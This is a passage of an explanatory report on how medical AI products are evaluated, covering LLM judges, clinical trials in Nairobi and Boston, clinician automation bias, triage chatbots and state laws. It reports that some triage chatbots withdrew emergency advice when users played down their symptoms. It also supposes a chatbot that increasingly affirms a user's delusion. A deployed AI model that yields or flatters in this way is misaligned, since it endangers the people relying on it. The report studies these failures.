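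AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each. On two automated measures, the repeated answers were 94% and 97% similar in meaning. This suggests consistency, but "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are also very similar sentences, so a safety test should compare the doses directly.

### Grading explanations

OncoFlow, a third company, makes software that extracts facts from cancer patients' reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. It checked the extracted facts against clinical labels on 12,000 reports from a London NHS trust, and the best version was up to 90% accurate. It had no comparable labels for checking the software's explanations. Instead, OncoFlow used statistical tools to estimate which facts had most influenced an output, had the model write out its reasoning, and asked clinicians whether the results were meaningful.

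In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75% called understanding the AI's reasoning extremely important, and only one would accept a recommendation without it. These answers show what clinicians want, but not whether the explanations were true or helped anyone catch an error. OncoFlow could test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors by giving them a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many wrong ones they accept in each case.

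### When to accept a machine grader

A regulator would need evidence of the judge's independence, its performance on a sample graded by people, and its error rate. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the judge be independent of both the product's maker and the foundation model's developer, which is a sensible response to self-preference. An independent judge may still share blind spots with the product, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

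*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a useful design for the human sample. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics marked 159 answers covering 53 conditions, without seeing each other's verdicts or the machine judge's. Their majority vote became the reference. The acceptance rule is weaker, because one way the judge could pass was if the 95% confidence interval around its macro F1 included the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens that interval and makes passing easier. A regulator could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed value.

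The judge's error rate matters most when a product is close to the pass mark. If 50 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and the judge misses 10% of them, the measured failure rate is 4.5% instead of 5%. The same miss rate could change the result for the symptom checker in the earlier example, which could fail at most 7 of its 300 emergencies. If it fails 8, it will still pass if the judge misses at least one of them, and the chance of that is 57% (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>).

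Judges also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly fails 2% of the 950 good replies, it reports 64 failures, or 6.4%. A regulator who knows both error rates can recover the true figure by subtracting 2% from 6.4% and dividing the result by 0.88, which is the 90% detection rate minus the 2% false alarm rate. This gives 5%, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on this product as on the sample used to measure them.

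Measuring those rates takes more bad replies than a random sample usually contains. If clinicians regrade 200 of the 1,000 replies, they will find about 10 dangerous ones. A judge that caught 9 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 60% to 98%. With 100 planted errors, as in the Philips design, a judge that caught 90 would have a narrower range of 83% to 94%. Planted errors, such as swapping left and right, may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes by itself, so the sample should also include real failures clinicians have found.

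LLM judges can have low error rates on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges used for tasks such as extracting a final diagnosis from a reply found at least 96% of what they were meant to find, though only one clinician checked them.

Any such rate applies to one judge on one kind of criterion. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single case and stricter on HealthBench's general ones, so no fixed adjustment converts one judge's scores into the other's. A maker that replaces its judge should have the new one regrade the old transcripts before reporting that its product has improved.

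## Testing with clinicians and in clinics

Benchmarks test a symptom checker only on fictional patients described in fact sheets. The second stage of the FDA's proposed assessment, clinical confirmation, would test it on real patients' data, real people or both. Innolitics lists the five approaches in the agency's discussion paper, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure: tests on past cases, shadow deployment, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. The level of testing required would depend on the product's risk, and the FDA accepts that some products might not need a prospective study.

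### From old records to live trials

In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the product on existing inputs from real patients. For software that summarises hospital stays, these might be 500 old records, complete with the misspellings, missing results and contradictory entries that benchmark writers tend to remove. The method is cheap and puts no patient at risk of bad care, though the maker has to protect privacy. The FDA would let makers add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. Chatbots are harder to test this way. The maker can check a symptom checker's first reply to "chest feels tight" but not its second, because the record has no answers to questions that nobody asked the patient at the time.

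Shadow deployment runs the product on live cases but hides its outputs from the people giving care. It can expose problems that testing on old records would miss, such as a microphone that fails in a noisy room. The MHRA reports that when Tortus ran its ambient scribe this way, content outside the scribe's intended purpose appeared in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. This happened in ordinary consultations, without anyone trying to manipulate the scribe. The guardrail against manipulation made no significant difference in live use, so another control may explain the fall to 20%.

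A shadow run cannot show whether clinicians would notice the software's mistakes, because its outputs are hidden from them. It also creates an ethical problem, since the software may correctly flag a heart attack that staff have missed. Researchers need to agree beforehand on a rule for when to alert staff.

Medical schools examine students with actors trained to play patients, and a chatbot's maker can test it the same way. Unlike a patient simulated by software, an actor can misread a reply or lose patience with it, and the test can include emergencies too dangerous to study in a clinic. AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses, matched primary care doctors in tests with actors and did better in some respects, according to Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. But actors are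 not ill or frightened, and they know their scripts. They are also expensive, because 300 half-hour conversations take 150 hours of their time.

In clinician adjudication, qualified reviewers judge the product's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from software. This suits products whose outputs have no single right answer, and reviewers can notice dangers that no marking scheme anticipated. The maker has to pay for many hours of clinicians' time and accept that they will sometimes disagree. Reviewers who see only the written record can't tell whether it is true.

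Prospective studies follow patients from when the product enters their care. A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians at random to use the product or not, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the product. No other approach on the list can show whether patients end up healthier. But these studies are slow, and they expose patients to the product's mistakes. The largest trial described below used OpenAI's GPT-4o and enrolled patients in spring and summer 2025. By the time a journal accepted the results in June 2026, newer models had replaced GPT-4o. Innolitics, which would like the FDA to accept lighter evidence before sale, argues that premarket studies can bankrupt a company and describe only one version of its product.

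Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that makers of other devices already use them. She expects the difficulty to be in sample sizes and statistics, on which the FDA has asked for advice. The rarer the error a maker needs to rule out, the more cases it must test. To support a claim that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. That is feasible with old records but would require 1,500 hours of actors' time.

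### Choosing a comparator

The FDA suggests two comparators, a panel's consensus and a median clinician. The panel's consensus on the right response to each case serves as an answer key. A product can at best match the key, so the maker has to justify how far short it may fall. A product can, however, outperform the median clinician. To measure the median clinician's performance, the maker gives the same cases to a sample of ordinary clinicians and marks their answers against a panel's consensus or a confirmed diagnosis. If a product gets 170 of 200 cases right and the median family doctor gets 160, the product is 15 percentage points below the panel and 5 above the doctor.

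Experts in the MHRA's programme faced the same choice. Some wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee this accuracy themselves.

According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether makers should sometimes compare a product with the care a patient would probably get without it, such as a delayed specialist appointment or no care at all. This is a lower standard, and a symptom checker that is worse than the median doctor might still meet it by helping someone who has nobody to ask at 3 a.m. But the comparison would overstate the product's benefit if many of its users would otherwise have called a doctor, so the maker would need evidence about who uses it and what they would have done instead.

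Digital Health Insights reports that, for a tool clinicians use, the FDA suggests the right thing to measure may be the clinician and the software together. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes two common designs. Comparing clinicians with and without the tool helps a hospital decide whether to buy it. Comparing the model alone with the model plus a clinician shows what the clinician's review adds.

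### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o as the officer fills it in. A green tick means the model found no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the officer may ignore, and a red pop-up blocks further work until the officer acknowledges it.

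*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed patients' records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

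Because the physicians judged written records, a tool that prompted officers to write fuller notes could reduce the error count without changing treatment. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, it found larger reductions, of 19% and 22%. Self-preference is one possible reason, since OpenAI made both the grader and the model behind the tool. OpenAI and Penda staff wrote the study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial, in which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient might apply it to the next. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control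 group.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. In absolute terms, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

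Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result. There was less improvement on measures closer to what officers did. The researchers found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

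Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the tool is safe, because detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The primer notes that researchers can easily trace a change in note quality to the software, while deaths matter far more but have many other causes. Penda also audits its officers regularly, which may have left little room for improvement. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, or handle its mistakes less well.

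### AMIE in Boston

After earlier tests with actors, Brodeur and colleagues, who work at Google and Boston-area hospitals, tested the chatbot AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. A doctor watched every chat by video link and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm.

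No doctor had to stop a chat with AMIE, but with 100 patients, the true rate of necessary stops could still be about 3%. The supervising doctors corrected AMIE's errors in a conversation afterwards, so a chat could contain a false statement without being stopped. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Clinic staff had also already screened out emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack.

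AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and receiving AMIE's transcript and list before the visit. The comparison may also have favoured AMIE, because its suggestions could have influenced the diagnosis in the patient's chart, which the researchers used as the correct answer. Every patient used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether it improved care.

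### Why regulators rely on human review

In Nairobi and Boston, the software could affect treatment only through a clinician. Regulators give makers considerable credit for this arrangement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, the American decision-support exemption applies only if a professional can check the software's advice, and the FDA's risk grid ranks supervised action as less risky than autonomous action.

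Clinicians can catch some of the software's errors, but the share they catch may fall as the software improves. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating when the software has only the words "chest feels tight". If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician catches 80% of the errors, errors reach patients in 1% of cases. Suppose a better version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the clinician now expects it to be right and catches only 20% of the errors. Errors then reach patients in 0.8% of cases, almost as many as before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many.

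Training does not remove the tendency to accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in summer 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that they worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions, but only for some cases, according to the registry entry *Trust or Verify?*. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

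That trial had no group without AI, so the lower scores could reflect harm from bad advice, the loss of good advice or both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone before seeing the answer from CORA, a language model that cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

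The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When no source seemed to support CORA, physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25. When at least one source did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. Still, the result raises doubts about the American exemption, which treats a chance to inspect the basis for advice as protection against error. These physicians inspected the sources and still often abandoned a correct answer when one seemed to support CORA.

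The AHA, which represents American hospitals, wants the FDA to make permanent its leniency towards software that offers a single recommendation. CORA also gave a single answer, with sources. Showing clinicians two or three options might prompt more thought, but neither study tested this.

### When scrutiny fades

Most experiments on wrong advice last a few hours, while a doctor may use the same scribe for years. In live testing, Tortus's scribe had a precision of 0.989, so roughly one item in 90 was wrong. A doctor who checks dozens of items without finding a mistake has little reason to read the next one closely. Experts at the MHRA's workshops warned that scrutiny can fall as users grow familiar with a reliable system, and the agency concluded that makers should not treat human review as a fixed safety control. The experts were judging a likely trend, as the programme did not measure doctors'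 attention over time.

The warning applies even when nobody changes the product. One possibility with NHS England's discharge summariser was that staff would gradually review its drafts less deeply. For DeepX AI, a skin cancer triage tool, the question was whether its maker could agree a plan with regulators to reduce clinicians' confirmation of its outputs in stages. A planned reduction at least gives the maker a chance to measure what the clinicians were contributing.

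Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies from before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video, including only those that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

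The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the fall. The software also did one narrow task, and skill at spotting growths on a screen may fade differently from skill at diagnosis. But if the effect is real, it weakens human review, and reminding doctors to concentrate would not fix this, because a doctor who no longer recognises an adenoma cannot notice that the software has missed one.

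### Testing the reviewer

A maker that relies on human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many errors the reviewers catch. The most direct method is to plant errors among correct outputs, much as Philips did to test its automated judge. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, according to the registry entry on Syfrah.

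Putting errors in half the test cases yields plenty of data from a few cases, but it can make reviewers look more vigilant than they are. A doctor who sees an error in every second case soon becomes suspicious, while a user of Tortus's scribe sees one in about every 90 items. Invented cases can also make reviewers look less vigilant than they are, since doctors may take less care when no patient is at risk. A hospital could get closer to normal conditions by planting occasional errors in live work and removing them after the clinician signs but before they reach the patient's record. Collecting enough data this way would be slow because the errors would be rare.

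Override rates are easier to collect, because the software can log every time a clinician rejects its advice, but they are also easier to misread. Suppose software gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a clinician overrides 50. The number of overrides matches the number of errors, but if the clinician chose at random, only two or three of the overridden outputs were wrong and the rest were correct.

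The Penda trial shows how much an expert check can add. A panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases, so the officers seem to have passed up a lot of good advice. Without the panel's judgement, the 232 cases might have looked like healthy independence. The officers may have had reasons they did not write down. The panel also did not review green ticks, where a mistake by the model would have given the officer no warning.

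The MHRA's experts considered two indirect signals, how long clinicians spend on review and how heavily they edit. Either can mislead, because a doctor may approve a note quickly if it is short and correct, or rewrite a good one for style. A sharp fall in one doctor's review time would justify checking that doctor's recent notes, but it would not prove carelessness.

None of these measures counts the errors that reviewers introduce. To count them, a tester has to compare the software's answers with the final decisions on the same cases. Chanda and colleagues report the counts needed to do this. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians gave a wrong answer in 67 of those. The physicians with CORA therefore made 128 errors, fewer than the 215 they made alone but more than the 92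 CORA made alone. These were multiple-choice questions with all the facts on the page, so the physicians could not learn more by examining a patient. A maker that claims human review makes its product safer could run the same count in a clinic, where physicians could examine their patients.

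## Systems that advise patients directly

A clinician who reviews a chatbot's advice may catch a mistake, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no medical training and may not know which facts to mention. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about their health every day. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

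### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared language models working alone with the same models used by members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right next step for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each. In autumn 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice.

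Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people on next steps and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The fall from 95% to 35% is the most striking result, but choosing the right next step matters more for safety, because a person who calls an ambulance without knowing what is wrong will still get help. The models alone chose the right next step only a little more than half the time, and the study found no sign that they helped or harmed their users in making that choice.

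In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations. But they suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

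Tests without human participants predicted these failures poorly. The models usually passed exam questions on the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients chose the right next step 57% of the time, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right either every time or never, whereas real people varied. The ten-turn emergency test described earlier relies on simulated patients, so a symptom checker could pass it and still fail with real users.

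The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. Someone who is really ill can describe how the pain feels and has more reason to take care, though fear may make it harder to explain the problem. OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will do better.

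Some newer evidence suggests that chatbots can make up for users' omissions by asking more questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user steer the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate when compared with diagnoses that some users had received from their own clinicians. The study measured whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the right one, but did not measure whether people went on to seek the right care.

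General-purpose models often answer too soon. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models patients' messages in stages, so that the right response was sometimes to ask for more information. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for it in only 33.5% of those cases. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified every reply, so its errors could have affected the result at both stages.

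### Testing ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

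It told patients to wait 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), but made no such mistakes in a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke. It recommended unnecessary care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

News reports focused on the 51.6% error rate, which is based on 64 responses to only four cases. The cases covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The responses provide a lot of information about these four cases but little about emergencies in general.

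The test format also affected the rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health.

- In the original format, which demanded a single letter and forbade questions, the models rated the emergencies too low 17% of the time.
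- When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the rate was 50%.
- When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with one letter, it was 21%.

Every free-text reply scored as an error included advice to be seen soon, usually the same day, which LLM judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these replies also included advice to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The physician who checked a sample of replies considered this advice safe and did not agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But conditional advice protects only patients who take the reading and act on it, and the Oxford results give reason to doubt that everyone would.

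OpenAI objected to the test on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was limiting the number of users while work on safety continued. The point about follow-up questions is fair, but the Oxford participants could exchange as many messages as they liked and still did poorly. In July 2026, the company began offering the health feature to users across the United States, who can connect it to their medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

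A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT, now performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Xiao, Liao and colleagues ran a more informative, independent test of newer models in July 2026 (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). They put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots, and physicians graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Among the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

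The 8% is based on only 50 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The cases and the scoring also differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the difference between the two results does not measure how much the technology improved between January and July.

### Under-escalation and over-escalation

A triage system can fail by recommending too little care (under-escalation) or too much (over-escalation). As with the alarms described earlier, lowering the cut-off for sending someone to hospital reduces under-escalation but increases over-escalation.

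The table applies this to the symptom checker from earlier sections, with 1,000 users, of whom 20 have an emergency. It assumes that the program gives each user a suspicion score, and that the scores separate users with an emergency from the rest well, with an AUROC of about 0.96.

| Cut-off for emergency advice | Emergencies missed, out of 20 | Other users sent needlessly, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
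| High | 4 | 48 |
| Medium | 2 | 109 |
| Low | 1 | 192 |

Moving from the high to the medium cut-off catches two more emergencies and sends 61 more people to hospital needlessly. Catching one more emergency after that sends another 83 people needlessly. A maker that reports only the share of emergencies its program catches can raise that share by lowering the cut-off, without improving the program. A better program, which separated emergencies from other cases more clearly, could miss two emergencies while sending only about 42 people needlessly.

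Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, project a similar trade-off for emergency departments. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. No hospital has observed these modelled effects.

ChatGPT Health made both errors often in its test, so changing the cut-off alone would not have fixed both. Lowering it would have caught more of the asthma attacks but sent even more people with sore throats to the doctor. Gathering more information, or postponing the decision when the facts are unclear, can reduce both errors. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing a reply. Using only basic details and answers about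 warning signs, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users, with a 5% error margin. The other half would need more questions.

A chatbot may also apply a different cut-off as a conversation continues. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis at first, but often withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. In a Kenyan deployment, the advice initially stayed the same in only two of nine scenarios. After revisions, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept to their advice in every scenario. A program that never changed its advice would also pass this test, so makers should include users who add a reassuring fact.

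### Mental health

The urgency of a psychiatric case depends heavily on what people say about their thoughts and how they have changed, as there is no equivalent of a glucose reading. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 cases with four levels of urgency. They recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors across all cases, 763 were too urgent. When the right answer was an assessment within a week, they chose it only about 20% of the time.

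These chatbots leaned heavily towards caution. That is the safer direction, but someone who mentions a bad month and is told to go to hospital may decide not to confide in anyone again. The test was also easier than real use, because the chatbot received all the important facts of each case in a single message, typically more than 500 words long. Weilnhammer and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot has to draw the facts out.

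Studies have found that chatbots respond inconsistently to people at risk of suicide. In the ChatGPT Health test, a banner offering a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 cases in one set that mentioned suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner was less reliable in some higher-risk cases than in lower-risk ones, and that medical details irrelevant to the danger could affect whether it appeared. In 2025 McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, asked three chatbots 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated the risk of answering each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between the lower risk levels.

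All three studies graded individual replies, but harm to mental health can build up over weeks. Suppose a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees with him slightly more each evening. A grader might pass every reply even though together they strengthened his delusion. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Medical Economics reports an estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

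Frequent use also increases exposure to rare failures. If a chatbot mishandles one sensitive message in 500, someone who sends it ten such messages a night for two months has about a 70% chance of getting at least one bad reply. This assumes that failures are independent, which is optimistic if safeguards weaken as a conversation grows.

Testers can simulate long-term use. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT and Gemini acted as therapists for simulated patients. The researchers ran each pairing several times, because the same starting point can lead to different conversations. Simulation can expose dangerous patterns before anyone is hurt, but the Oxford study gives reason to doubt that real patients will behave like simulated ones.

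### The FDA's advisers and the Therabot trial

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. The agency started with an imaginary prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, then asked how the answers would change if people could buy it without a prescription or if it treated children.

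Members of the FDA advisory committee wanted clinical trials that had suitable comparison groups and measured harms as well as symptoms. They also asked for reliable detection of suicidal thoughts, a way for a human to step in, clear labelling, and monitoring after sale. They were more cautious about products for children and products that don't involve a clinician. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA.

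The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). Among people with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. The gap remained at eight weeks, and the other conditions also improved more with Therabot.

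These are large differences, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People who use any new service may improve because they expect to or because they receive attention, while people told to wait may put off seeking other help. A trial against a non-therapeutic chatbot, or against ordinary therapy, would show more clearly what Therabot adds.

Staff also read the conversations during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over concerns for a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a closely supervised chatbot, and removing the supervision would change the treatment. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users had come to serious harm, the true rate could be almost 3%.

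### State laws

American states have moved faster than the FDA. Their laws cover two overlapping kinds of product: chatbots that offer therapy, and companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or other continuing relationship.

| State and start date | Main requirements | Does it require test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell users' identifiable health information | No, but a supplier gains a legal defence by filing a safety policy that describes its testing |
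| Nevada, July 2025 | Suppliers may not claim that AI can provide mental health care | No |
| Illinois, August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy by AI, and licensed therapists may use AI only for support tasks | No |
| New York, November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person | No |
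| California, January 2026 | Companion chatbot operators must publish a suicide-prevention protocol, disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled, and give children extra protection | No, but annual reports from July 2027 must count crisis referrals |

The five laws mostly require disclosures and procedures. None of them makes a company submit test results or reach a pass mark. New York, for example, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to show the state how often it works.

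Utah comes closest to asking for behavioural evidence. To qualify for the legal defence, a supplier must describe how it tests the chatbot, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A supplier would need to compare its chatbot with human therapists to know whether it met this standard, and even the Therabot trial made no such comparison. But the law requires only a description of the testing, so a supplier could qualify without publishing any results.

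California's annual reports will contain behavioural evidence from live use, but the number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. If an operator's referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000, its chatbot may have become better at detecting danger, gained users or started raising more false alarms. The state would need to know how many users were at risk and how many of them the chatbot missed.

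Illinois bans AI therapy regardless of the evidence for it. Its law bars therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with their clients, so its wording appears to exclude even a supervised service like Limbic's Unpacked, which the FDA has admitted to a pilot. The ban protects people from untested therapy but gives makers no reason to gather better evidence for use in Illinois.

### Whether consumer chatbots should face device review

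Most general-purpose chatbots fall outside device review because their makers do not present them as medical products. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company as saying it designed the feature to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". A company that sold a symptom checker for that purpose would probably need the FDA's permission.

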